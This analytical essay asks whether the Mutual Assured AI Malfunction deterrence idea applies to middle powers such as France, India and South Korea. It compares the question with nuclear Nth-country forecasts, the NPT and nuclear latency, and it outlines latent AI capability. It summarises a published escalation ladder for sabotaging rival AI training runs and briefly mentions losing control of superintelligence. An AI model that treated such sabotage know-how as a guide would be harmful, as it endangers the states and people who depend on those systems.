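# Middle Powers Entering Frontier AI and Whether Great-Power Deterrence Applies to Them

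## The states that AI deterrence theory leaves out

AI deterrence is the idea that states can keep one another from building dangerously powerful artificial intelligence by threatening to disable the projects that would produce it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang set out the best-known version in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), with the United States and China in mind. Other governments also want their own advanced AI, and some have the money, industry or scientists to attempt it. This raises the questions of whether the same threats apply to them and whether threats still work when there are many such states. Nuclear strategists asked a similar question around 1960 about what would happen if one more country, and then another, acquired the bomb. They called it the Nth-country problem.

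Suppose the South Korean government announces that it will train a frontier AI model, one of the most capable in the world, on chips it controls. The US government could threaten the project, negotiate limits or inspections in return for accepting it, supply chips and engineers in the hope of gaining influence, or ignore it on the assumption that it will never matter much. The Chinese government has the same options, and neither government can be sure what the other will do.

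Several middle-power governments and companies are already investing in advanced AI. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), Japan's Noetra project has investment from 44 companies and organisations and plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips. South Korea backs a competition among domestic consortia to build a "sovereign" model, and France has Mistral, a company that develops models and sells computing capacity. These efforts do not put a third state at the frontier. Brookings rates the Korean models below the best American and Chinese ones, and expects no middle power to match either country at every layer from chips to applications.

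A middle power is any state other than the United States and China with enough wealth, industry, technical talent or military strength to shape the outcome in AI, though usage varies. *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a call for research proposals from Astralis Foundation, gives Britain, France, Germany, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore as examples, without fixing a list. It does not mention India, Israel or the Gulf monarchies, which are harder cases for anyone thinking about threats.

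An entrant is a state that gains the ability to train frontier AI under its own control. Hosting an American company's data centre or paying for access to a model does not make a state an entrant. The states that might become entrants, and that differ enough to compare usefully, are France, India, Israel, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and South Korea. France, India and Israel have nuclear weapons, though Israel does not admit it. South Korea relies on American protection and makes memory chips that American firms need. The two Gulf states have capital and energy but buy most of their technology abroad. Britain and Japan are useful comparisons because both are technically strong and closely tied to Washington.

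Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. Developers train such a model by passing enormous amounts of data through a network of numbers and adjusting those numbers until the model performs well. The final numbers are the model weights, and anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. Compute is the capacity of AI chips to train models, run them, and carry out the research for new ones.

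Superintelligence, which does not yet exist, would be AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues think the most likely route to it is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace. Even if these copies sped up overall progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. Much of the fear in this subject arises because such a speedup could turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody can close.

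### Deterrence and what resembles it

Deterrence means persuading a state not to act by threatening a response that would leave it worse off than if it had not acted. It aims to influence a decision the state has not yet made. If Washington told Seoul in private that a training run above a certain size would bring sanctions, and Seoul shelved its plan for such a run in response, deterrence would have succeeded without outsiders seeing anything happen.

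Compellence is a threat meant to make a state stop something it has already begun. It is usually harder than deterrence, because a government that halts a running programme has already spent the money and must back down in public, whereas it could have dropped a plan and pretended it never had one. Timing therefore matters a good deal in the South Korean example, because a threat from Washington starts to become compellence once Seoul has made its announcement and ordered the chips.

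A great power can deny another state the chips, models or know-how it needs to build what it wants. This limits what the state can do without persuading it to change its aims. For example, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese firms rent. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the same week that Chinese buyers were ordering few of the Nvidia chips still available to them because they were trying to build their own.

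A preventive attack uses force or sabotage to stop a capability before it exists. The standard example of one without open force is the Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant. Such an attack can succeed in secret, unlike a threat, which gives a state a reason to change its plans only if the state hears it.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a regime in which a state that bids for AI dominance expects its rivals to disable the project. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. The name MAIM plays on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side could attack without being destroyed in return.

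AI deterrence theory starts from the fear that a rival state will build superintelligence. If that state keeps control of the system, it might develop weapons that overwhelm everyone else, perhaps including the means to neutralise their nuclear forces. If it loses control, other countries are in danger too. Its rivals therefore have reason to stop the project whichever outcome they think is more likely.

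The next premise is that rivals can stop such a project. Training at the frontier needs very large data centres, which are easy to find and hard to defend, and AI companies guard their secrets poorly. A state could bury its facilities, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would then take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal insiders would still be a danger. A government that wants a monopoly must therefore assume that rivals will wreck its project before it is finished, so it holds back. Superintelligence then arrives later, ideally under some form of joint supervision.

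"Superintelligence Strategy" describes interference that escalates from espionage to covert sabotage that degrades a training run, then to open cyberattacks on a data centre or its power supply, then to physical strikes, and finally to wider hostilities beyond AI. The paper considers physical strikes probably unnecessary. It recommends that governments make the order of these steps clear in advance, so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a war. It also recommends data centres far from cities, and inspections that can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service.

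In a reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) points out that mutual assured destruction rests on retaliation, whereas MAIM rests on preemption. A state sabotages a rival's project because it sees a threat coming, without waiting to be attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme. In the terms above, MAIM deters by threatening a preventive attack. If a state races ahead regardless, they recommend stepping up the interference until it slows down, which is compellence. Their definition of deterrence, "shaping others' perception of risk to influence their behavior", is broad enough to cover both.

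The looseness may do little harm between two superpowers that watch each other constantly. It is more dangerous for a weaker state, because a great power could sabotage that state's project without first issuing a threat.

A tidier statement of the argument comes from Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, who reduces it to three claims:

1. China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
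2. China will then take action that sets American AI development back by at least six months.
3. The United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

Delaney puts the three claims at roughly 70, 60 and 60 per cent, each assuming the previous ones hold, and multiplies them to get about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM operates as described. The figures are one researcher's judgement, but they show how several plausible steps can lead to a conclusion that is less likely than not. Delaney reaches this estimate despite finding the strategic logic fairly strong, and adds that the logic fits any pair of rivals. That may be true, but replacing the United States with South Korea makes the first claim much harder to believe and the third much easier.

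Delaney also separates the prediction that MAIM will happen from the recommendation that governments should try to make it happen and keep it stable, and notes that the original paper defends both. The paper is not quite consistent on the prediction. Its abstract says MAIM "already describes" the position of the AI superpowers, but the questions and answers at the back call it a dynamic that "may soon exist" between major powers.

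The later wording is easier to defend. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves require that each side's readiness to sabotage be common knowledge, meaning that each side knows it and knows that the other knows it. Their evidence is mostly that states would want to stop a rival and that data centres are vulnerable. This is good evidence that sabotage is possible, but it doesn't show that Washington or Beijing has held back from anything because of that possibility.

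### Neither superpower nor rogue actor

MAIM is one part of a larger strategy, and the other parts determine who falls under it. Hendrycks and colleagues assign deterrence to the superpowers, whose intent it is supposed to restrain. For "rogue actors" they prescribe nonproliferation, which works on capabilities: governments track AI chips much as they track enriched uranium, guard model weights against theft and block dangerous uses. They define rogue actors as terrorist groups and small pariah states. (The remaining part, competitiveness, concerns how a state builds up its own economy and armed forces.)

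France is neither an AI superpower nor a rogue actor, and the same is true of India, South Korea and other middle powers. Hendrycks and colleagues treat rogue actors separately from superpowers because rogue actors are less predictable, so threats may not work on them. A French government can weigh a threat as well as any other, which would place France with the superpowers, but it may not belong there if the test is whether its project could endanger a superpower's survival. Under nonproliferation, chips are supposed to go to "legitimate actors for legitimate purposes". France is surely a legitimate actor, but Washington would have to decide whether a French attempt to build frontier AI is a legitimate purpose.

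In a table that compares looser and stricter policies, the three authors favour a "multipolar regime with responsible states" for AI that could be used as a weapon. This hints at a third category of state and seems to leave room for more than two powers. But they don't say what makes a state responsible, how it would come to be recognised as such, or who would judge. A middle power could take the phrase as an invitation and then find that a great power disagrees.

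The core of the theory applies more widely than the division suggests. Under the theory, a state can expect to lose its project "if *any* rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk". Neither the builder nor the saboteur has to be a superpower, and with many states in both roles the situation could become very unruly. Hendrycks and Khoja go further, arguing that if a state hands AI research over to machines, even its allies would have grounds for alarm, because a loss of control would threaten them too. This is the strongest reason to think MAIM might cover a middle power. The fear of an accident depends much less than the fear of domination on who is building and how far ahead they are, provided the builder is advanced enough to cause one.

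Third countries appear in this literature, usually as saboteurs. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a nation with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models. Delaney also thinks Russia may have more reason than China to attack, since it cannot compete in any other way. The literature pays far less attention to third countries that build something worth attacking. Opponents of racing also often assume there are only two competitors. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), for example, warn against the race in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* but still describe it as a contest between Washington and Beijing.

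Diplomacy on AI has also left out states other than the US and China. In September 2026 the White House announced a US-China "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent told reporters that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The two leaders were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (García Herrero, 2026) says that the rest of the world, Europe included, "is not part of the conversation". The incident channel is also bilateral, so if a South Korean training run failed in suspicious circumstances, Seoul would need another way to ask who was responsible.

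## The Nth-country problem in nuclear history

American nuclear strategists in the 1950s also thought mainly about one rival, the Soviet Union, which had tested an atomic bomb in 1949. Britain followed in 1952, but it was an ally. In April 1957 the State Department asked the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) to study what officials called the "fourth country" problem, meaning who would get the bomb next and what would happen then. The CIA and the other intelligence agencies replied with the first of a series of National Intelligence Estimates (joint written judgements for the government) on the subject. The National Security Archive's *National Intelligence Estimates of the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* (2005) collects the estimates of the first ten years.

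France became the fourth country to test a nuclear weapon in February 1960, when it exploded a bomb in Algeria. Nobody could say how many more countries would follow, so analysts began to write of the "Nth country", with N standing for an unspecified number. The RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, issued a memorandum on the "Nth country" problem the same month. *The Nth Country Problem And Arms Control* (1960), a pamphlet from the National Planning Association, combined a committee's statement on arms control with a technical report by Davidon, Kalkstein and Hohenemser.

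### Why officials expected the number to grow

Fear of an Nth country began with the spread of nuclear technology. By 1963, states without nuclear weapons had more than a hundred reactors running or under construction, most of them small research reactors, according to the CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963). Uranium had become easier to buy, and any interested government could hire technicians. In its early stages, a programme to make plutonium for bombs was also hard to distinguish from a peaceful one.

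Costs were falling too. The agencies thought a country with a reasonable industrial base could reach its first explosion for $140 million to $180 million, and then make one or two weapons a year for $20 million to $30 million annually. The upper figure for the first explosion is a little under $1 billion in 2005 dollars. According to *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy 2004), Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told President Kennedy in February 1963 that the cost might drop further, by a factor of two to five. A serious arsenal cost far more. France had already spent $2.5 billion on its nuclear programme, at least two-thirds of it on military projects.

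Spreading technology and falling costs only increase the number of countries that *could* build a bomb. To conclude that many of them *would*, officials also had to assume that each new nuclear state gives others a reason to follow. Miller (2015), in *Nuclear Dominoes, US Nonproliferation Policy, and the NPT*, defines this nuclear domino effect as one state's acquisition of nuclear weapons significantly raising the probability that a second state will acquire them.

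Miller lists six ways that one country's getting a bomb can lead others to get one. A rival may want its own bomb for protection, or a government may want the same prestige. Scientists and officials in other countries who already favour a bomb may win the argument at home. The new nuclear state may share what it knows. Other governments may also learn from its example that the political penalties are bearable, or that a country no richer than theirs can manage the engineering.

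American officials expected more accidental detonations as more countries acquired nuclear weapons, partly because safety measures are expensive and easy to skip. They also worried that a local war between new nuclear states could draw in the superpowers. However, U.S. agencies acknowledged in 1963 that nuclear weapons would make regional enemies more cautious.

### The forecasts and the outcome

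On 21 March 1963 Kennedy told reporters he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and fifteen or twenty by 1975. Later in the same press conference he said there might be 25 at some point in the 1970s (Gard 2012, *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*). Lavoy traces the warning to a memorandum from the month before, in which McNamara named eight countries that might have the bomb by 1973 (China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel) and expected many more to follow as costs fell.

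In 1957, the intelligence agencies thought it nearly certain that an increasing number of countries would get nuclear weapons within a decade. State Department analysts contributing to that estimate named France, Sweden and West Germany as likely to do so, according to Burr's *Questions Pondered by State Department Intelligence*. Only France did. But in June 1963, three months after Kennedy's warning, the agencies wrote that there would be no widespread proliferation over the next ten years, even though eight more countries had the means.

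The table below combines McNamara's February 1963 ratings of those eight countries' motivation with the agencies' June 1963 estimates of how long each would need to test a device once it had decided to.

| Country | Time to a first device | Motivation | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Possibly as early as 1964 | High | Tested in October 1964 |
| Israel | 2–3 years | Moderate to high | Had a usable weapon by 1967 |
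| West Germany | 4–5 years | Moderate | No weapons |
| Sweden | 2–3 years | Unclear | Secret research, but no weapons |
| India | 4–5 years | Low, but depends on China | Tested a device in 1974 and built an arsenal later |
| Italy | 5–6 years | Low | No weapons |
| Japan | 5–6 years | Very low, but depends on China | No weapons |
| Canada | 1–2 years | Very low | No weapons |

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them. Kennedy feared that there would be fifteen or twenty nuclear powers by 1975, but there were six that year, plus India, which had tested a device it called peaceful. Pakistan and North Korea were not among the agencies' eight countries or the 19 in McNamara's longer table.

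Later estimates varied in accuracy. In October 1964, days after China's first test, the agencies thought the chances were better than even that India would decide to build a bomb within a few years, and that Israel had probably not yet decided to build one. But Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion had taken the basic decisions in 1962, as Burr (2012) points out in *New Release Reports Country-by-Country Nuclear Capabilities*, and the agencies had come closer to the truth a year earlier. By 1966 they considered India the only country likely to start a weapons programme soon. They underestimated what South Africa could do alone, believing it would need substantial outside help.

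### The Livermore experiment

If any competent country could work out how to build a nuclear bomb, keeping designs secret would not limit the number of nuclear-armed countries for long. Lawrence Livermore Laboratory in California, which designs American nuclear weapons, ran the Nth Country Experiment to learn how hard the design problem was. The National Security Archive (2025) has published the declassified parts of the project's records.

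In the spring of 1964 the laboratory gave the task to two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. None of them had worked on weapons. They were to design a bomb with a "militarily significant" yield, one that would give a small country more weight in its foreign relations. They could use the laboratory's computers but could read only unclassified literature, including the National Planning Association's pamphlet. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, because they might have learned from a weapons designer's expression that they were on the right track.

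The physicists had to choose a single fissile material because their imaginary country could afford only one. They could have finished sooner with a simpler uranium bomb of the Hiroshima type, but they chose plutonium and the harder implosion method, partly because it had more potential for development and partly because they found the problem more interesting. Two laboratory reviewers said that a real government might have cared more about quick results.

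The design was ready for a hypothetical test in April 1967, after about three person-years of work. The weapon would have been too big for a missile but small enough for an aeroplane or a truck. Experts at Livermore later told Dobson that it would have exploded with a force of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb.

The main expense would have been the plutonium. The report estimated that a reactor and processing plants would cost about $60 million to build and around $10 million a year to run, with several hundred staff. So the experiment suggests that fissile material was a much bigger barrier than design knowledge. But nobody built the weapon, and turning a drawing into a working device takes practical skill that papers do not convey. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report, doubted that just any three physicists could have done it. These three were in the top quarter of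 American physics PhDs. They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, unlike the wartime scientists at Los Alamos.

AI has a similar division between knowledge and materials, up to a point. Much of the knowledge needed to train a model is published, while the chips are expensive and come from few suppliers. But model weights have no nuclear equivalent, because a country that steals them needs only enough chips to run them, while a country that steals a bomb design still has to obtain plutonium.

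### Selective tolerance or opposition to all spread

American officials disagreed for years about whether they should mind if friendly countries got the bomb. President Eisenhower often did not mind. When Treasury officials suggested in 1957 that Washington threaten to cut military aid to France over its nuclear programme, he refused, saying this would sacrifice everything the United States had built up in NATO. Two years later he told his National Security Council that he could conceive of nothing worse than Israel and Egypt having nuclear weapons, but in the same meeting he considered giving nuclear information to West Germany, on the principle of having only one main enemy at a time.

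In 1958, the US Congress allowed the president to help allies that had already made "substantial progress" towards a bomb. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter later observed that this gave other allies a reason to start working towards one, so that they would qualify for help.

Kennedy disliked proliferation more than Eisenhower had, but he too made exceptions. In December 1962 he offered Britain Polaris missiles, and then made a similar offer to France, which declined. Miller attributes these offers partly to Kennedy's belief that West Germany would not inevitably follow Britain and France in acquiring nuclear weapons. Some officials wanted to go further. In 1961 the State Department's head of policy planning proposed helping India build a bomb before China did.

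The Kennedy administration also considered bombing China's nuclear sites jointly with the Soviet Union, but Moscow rejected the idea. It looked at covert strikes too, possibly with the Chinese nationalists on Taiwan. In 1964 a State Department planner judged that China's likely capability did not justify the political damage and military risks of an attack. That September, President Johnson's advisers decided that they would rather let China test than launch an unprovoked attack. A great power may therefore be able to attack an entrant, and want to stop it, but still decide that attacking would be worse than accepting it.

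China tested its first nuclear bomb on 16 October 1964. Miller argues that this test had a stronger effect than earlier ones because China was poor and its only nuclear-armed neighbour in Asia was the Soviet Union. Many governments could now imagine building a bomb, and several had a new reason to try. President Johnson appointed a Committee on Nuclear Proliferation under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defense secretary.

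Secretary of State Dean Rusk still thought that Japan or India might in some circumstances be better off with their own nuclear weapons. *A Way of Thinking About Nuclear Proliferation* (Rostow, 1964) urged the US government to study what drove each country's decision and act directly on those causes. Gilpatric thought that exceptions would ruin the whole policy. At a meeting in January 1965, he asked Rusk how a case-by-case approach could work "when each case has so much impact on others". McNamara, who had recently favoured a shared nuclear force for Asia, sided with Gilpatric the same day.

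The Committee on Nuclear Proliferation reported on 21 January 1965 that the world was "fast approaching a point of no return". It predicted that an Indian or Japanese bomb would probably lead Pakistan, Israel and Egypt to follow, and that Germany could not then be expected to abstain. It recommended a treaty open to all and separate inducements for each country. India might receive assurances against nuclear attack and help with prestigious science, for example, while Israel would lose American assurances if it built a bomb. The committee also wanted economic sanctions strong enough to reverse a country's decision to build nuclear weapons.

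Miller explains the change by arguing that a hostile state's bomb is plainly bad for Washington, whereas an ally's has mixed effects. An ally's bomb may strengthen deterrence against a shared enemy and free American forces for other uses, and stopping it can damage the alliance. Tolerating allies' bombs therefore makes sense until officials come to believe that an ally's bomb will lead to an enemy's.

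Other scholars explain the change differently. Coe and Vaynman think the superpowers learned from France and China that allies with nuclear weapons become harder to control. Swango thinks the treaty was aimed mainly at West Germany and India. Miller accepts that both accounts have some support but argues that policy changed after China's test, and applied to every country, mainly because of fear that each new nuclear power would lead others to seek the bomb. The timing fits, though officials were also thinking about control of allies then. Burr notes that the October 1964 estimate called the French and Chinese programmes "acts of defiance" and predicted that they would matter more than any further spread to smaller powers.

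Washington would face a similar choice if France or South Korea trained a frontier model. Officials might see an ally's model as harmless, or even useful against China, if they considered that ally alone, but they would view it less favorably if they expected Saudi Arabia or India to follow.

### The treaty of 1968

The superpowers could not agree on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) while Washington kept open the possibility of a Multilateral Force, a NATO nuclear fleet in which West Germany would have had a share. By the end of 1966, the Johnson administration had replaced that plan with consultation among allies, and the two sides had a tentative agreement. The NPT opened for signature in 1968.

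The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a bargain between unequal parties. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept international inspections to verify this. In return, they can share in peaceful nuclear technology. The nuclear states promise not to hand over weapons or help others make them, and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. *Nuclear Proliferation* (Kincade, 1995) explains that a country counts as a nuclear-weapon state only if it had "manufactured and exploded" a device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualify.

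Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea joined but later withdrew. *Atomic Logic* (Nordin, 2013) argues that American presidents weakened their own nonproliferation policy by making private compromises with Israel and India while pressing for general rules.

An AI treaty could offer a similar exchange by giving states access to advanced models if they agree not to train their own. Deciding which states belong in each group would be harder, though. A country that exploded a bomb in 1964 still has that ability even if others build better ones, but a company that trained a frontier model two years ago may now be well behind. A treaty that grouped states by a cutoff date would soon have some of them in the wrong group.

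### Why the forecasts failed

The intelligence agencies were broadly right in 1963 that few more countries would acquire nuclear weapons. Kennedy's public warning was further off, as was the Gilpatric committee's expectation that a chain reaction would begin, possibly within months. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, a study of American, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina, found that intelligence agencies did not habitually exaggerate the risk unless they anticipated an arms race. The American estimates of India fit this pattern. In June 1963 the agencies thought India probably would not start a weapons programme just because China had tested a device. Sixteen months later, just after the Chinese test, they gave better than even odds that it would.

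The simplest explanation for the alarming forecasts is that officials assumed countries that could build a bomb intended to. The motivation ratings in McNamara's table are good evidence for this, since they were a better forecast than the one Kennedy gave the public. Of the ten countries whose motivation McNamara rated low or very low, only India went on to build a bomb, after China had met the condition attached to India's rating. Among the countries still without weapons, he rated China, Israel and Egypt highest. China and Israel got the bomb, while Egypt asked Moscow and Beijing for one and was refused. Canada could have built one faster than almost any other country but had very little wish to.

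Later evidence supports the same conclusion. In 1985 the National Intelligence Council, which prepares the joint estimates, concluded that the incentives to go nuclear had been weaker than analysts once thought. Kincade noted in 1995 that fewer countries were seeking the bomb even though building one had become easier. One reason he gave is that a usable force requires far more than a prototype and is expensive and politically difficult to maintain. Domestic politics mattered in Sweden, where military leaders wanted nuclear weapons, the public largely did not, and the governing party put off the decision.

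This history is a reason not to count every country with good engineers and enough money as a future entrant in frontier AI. But more of the countries able to build a frontier model may also want one. Canada gave up little commercial value by not building a bomb, whereas a government with no military plans might still want a frontier model for its economy. On the other hand, a country with even the cheapest bomb remains a nuclear power, while an AI entrant has to keep up with the leaders' spending.

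Alliances, pressure and treaties also changed what countries wanted. India and Japan are a useful comparison because McNamara thought China would influence both. Japan had an American defence commitment, which Gilpatric's committee wanted to reaffirm. India had none, and the committee hoped to avoid giving it a formal guarantee. After China's test, India moved towards a bomb and Japan did not. The comparison is far from clean, since public opposition to nuclear weapons was also very strong in Japan. But in 1966 the American embassy in Bonn similarly judged that West Germany would almost certainly not build a bomb unless something like a reversal of American security policy left it afraid for its safety. Washington later used its protection as leverage to stop programmes in South Korea and Taiwan.

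Protection may be harder to offer in AI than it was with nuclear weapons. An American promise to defend Japan could replace some of the security that a Japanese bomb would have provided. Access to an American model could replace some of the benefits of a Japanese one, but Japan would not control the model, and the United States could withdraw access at any time.

The warnings may also have proved wrong because they prompted efforts to stop proliferation. Miller's documents show officials pressing for the treaty because they feared that each new nuclear state would lead to others. In June 1966 Johnson told his National Security Council that if India went nuclear, others "would undoubtedly follow". Where American efforts failed, proliferation did spread from China to India and then to Pakistan, which suggests that the fear had a basis. But the agencies already expected few new nuclear states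 in June 1963, before Johnson's policy hardened, so many countries might have abstained without it. The policy probably mattered most for states with real doubts, such as West Germany, and very little for Canada or Italy.

Warnings about AI could work in the same way, but only if governments with enough influence acted on them. In the 1960s the Soviet Union feared a West German bomb as much as the United States feared an Indian one, and their shared interest in preventing new nuclear powers made the Non-Proliferation Treaty possible. The United States and China may not share an interest in preventing a Saudi or South Korean frontier model, since either could hope to gain an ally by supplying the project.

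## Latent capability and the point at which a state has entered

The Non-Proliferation Treaty classes Japan with countries that have never had a reactor, because none of them has exploded a nuclear bomb. But Japan can make plutonium, and in 1999 the US Defense Intelligence Agency thought it could have a crude weapon within a year. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* (Fuhrmann 2024) gives other estimates, ranging from under six months to about two years.

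A state has nuclear latency if it has the means to build a weapon quickly but has not built one. Sagan's *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* measures latency by how soon a government could have a weapon if it chose to build one. A threshold state is a latent state that other governments know could build a weapon in a short time. There is no agreed cutoff for that time, but Japan qualifies under any reasonable one.

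### Measuring how close a state is

Harold Feiveson, who had worked at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wrote an early treatment of the subject, *Latent Proliferation* (1972). It used two measures. "Potential scope" is the size of the weapons programme a state could reasonably mount, and it changes slowly, along with the economy and the number of reactors. "Intensity" is how near the state is to having weapons. It rises as the state passes thresholds, in any order: turning research towards weapons, acquiring missiles or bombers, gaining independent control of nuclear material, and testing a device.

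Much of Feiveson's survey concerns who controls plutonium. A bomb needed about 10 kilograms of it, and Feiveson expected the world's civilian reactors to discharge over 30,000 kilograms a year by 1980. Japan had a plant for separating plutonium, but its foreign suppliers and international inspectors had rights over what its reactors produced. Feiveson concluded that Japan could not obtain plutonium free of these safeguards before 1977 without breaking an agreement. Israel already had the bomb, but the survey listed it as latent, partly because annual American visits to its reactor had evidently reassured Washington.

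Later researchers measured latent capability by counting the plants that make bomb material. Enrichment plants raise the share of uranium-235 in uranium, and reprocessing plants separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. A dataset by Fuhrmann and Tkach lists 31 countries that developed this capacity between 1939 and 2012, ten of which went on to build arsenals. *Influence Without Arms* (Fuhrmann 2024) describes a newer database of about 250 sites in 33 countries. Lodgaard, reviewing the book of the same name, divides the countries into three groups: 13 reached only partial latency, which means laboratory work yielding grams of material; ten reached full latency, with enough capacity for at least one bomb; and ten built weapons.

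Industrial capacity alone does not make a state latent in this sense. Poland is a sizeable industrial country that plans to build nuclear power stations, but it has no enrichment or reprocessing. Eighteen countries have tried to enrich uranium with centrifuges, and seven have succeeded. On average, they took ten years to reach a first demonstration plant and fifteen to reach a large one. Sagan criticises looser counts, such as Greenpeace's 2005 statement that 35 to 40 countries could build atomic weapons in several months. Fewer countries than that have ever run an enrichment or reprocessing plant.

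Other governments also pay more attention to a plant that is running than to the ability to build one. Fuhrmann points out that in the early 1980s Belgium could perhaps have built a bomb sooner than Argentina, because it had operated a reprocessing plant until 1974. Foreign governments worried about Argentina, which had an active programme, and hardly thought about Belgium.

A weapons programme is different again, because it involves a decision to build. Iraq had a programme in 1990 but never made a bomb, while Japan makes plutonium and has no programme. Fuhrmann calls a nuclear effort "unrestrained" if the leadership has decided to build the bomb, gives it high priority with broad support at home, and does not intend to turn back. Other latent states are "restrained", even if they consider building a bomb.

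### Whether latency helps the state that has it

Some governments have clearly thought that it does. Fuhrmann (2025) recounts in *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons* that in 1973 Spain, which was not yet in NATO, gave Henry Kissinger a study showing that it could build a nuclear weapon quickly. Spain was signaling that Washington should do more to protect it.

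*Atomic Leverage* (Volpe, 2017) studies this kind of bargaining in the histories of South Korea, Japan and North Korea. A state that wants concessions must convince Washington that it might build the bomb, and also that it will not do so if Washington grants them. The threat is hard to believe if the state has too little capability, and the promise is hard to believe if it has too much. Volpe finds that leverage is greatest in between, around the point where a state becomes able to produce bomb material. In an interview with the NPS Foundation, Volpe described the relationship between capability and leverage as an upside-down U.

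Statistical studies have produced conflicting results on whether latency also protects a state from attack. Fuhrmann and Tkach found preliminary evidence that other countries were less likely to start militarised disputes with latent states. Mehta and Whitlark studied violent disputes with a different research design and found no significant protection. They wrote that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence", having found that latent states were more likely to face American sanctions and to start disputes themselves.

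Fuhrmann's later work suggests that these averages combine two opposite effects. Fuhrmann measured how similarly pairs of rival states voted at the United Nations from 1946 to 2010, and compared the change after one rival gained enrichment or reprocessing with the change in similar pairs where neither had. Similarity rose by 8 to 12 per cent for at least six years if the programme was restrained, but fell by 10 to 32 per cent if it was unrestrained. Fuhrmann also reports that restrained latent states had fewer international crises and, if they were American allies, eventually hosted more US troops, while unrestrained ones ran a significant risk of preventive attack.

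The split between restrained and unrestrained programmes is plausible, but the voting result is weaker evidence of influence than it looks. A latent state and its rival can vote more alike because the latent state moved towards its rival. All the statistical work also has a selection problem. Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*, found that rivalries and alliances drive states to acquire latency much more than energy needs do. Because states in danger seek latency, it is hard to separate the effects of the plants from those of the danger.

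Volpe and Fuhrmann disagree about whether a state benefits from getting very close to a nuclear weapon. Fuhrmann thinks closer is better, provided the state can still show restraint, for instance by accepting inspections. Volpe doubts that promises of restraint remain convincing at that point. Part of the difference is that Volpe studies concessions extracted from Washington, while Fuhrmann mostly studies how states deter rivals.

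Japan and Iran show how much reactions to latent capability depend on what others believe about a state's intentions. Both could enrich uranium on a large scale, but few foreigners think Japan is racing for a bomb, while many American and Israeli officials thought Iran was. In April 2025 Fuhrmann wrote that Iran might still deter an attack if it could convince its enemies that enough of its programme would survive. Two months later Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear sites, although American intelligence agencies had said that spring that Iran was not building a weapon. Scholars can more easily call a state "restrained" in hindsight than rival governments can at the time.

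### The parts of latent AI capability

By analogy, a state has latent AI capability if it has not trained a frontier model but could do so within about a year of deciding to, using resources that no foreign government or company could withdraw. The one-year limit is arbitrary, but if it were much longer, the frontier would have moved by the time the state finished its model. A threshold state in AI could train a frontier model within a few months, and other governments would know this.

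The ingredients are chips, electricity, engineers, knowledge of algorithms, and access to the weights of strong existing models. The table gives rough judgements of how quickly a state could put each to use. Some of the delays overlap, since a government can recruit engineers while builders put up the data centre.

| Part | If the state already has it | If it has to acquire it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips under national control | Weeks to clear and reconnect them, then a few months of training | A year or more, or never if exporters refuse |
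| Electricity | No delay | Months with gas turbines on site, often years for a large grid connection |
| Engineers who have trained large models | Weeks to reassign them | Months to recruit abroad, years to train at home |
| Algorithmic knowledge | No delay | Days for published methods, months or years to rediscover secret ones |
| Strong model weights | Days to run the model, weeks to adapt it | Immediate for open models, while closed ones require a deal or theft |

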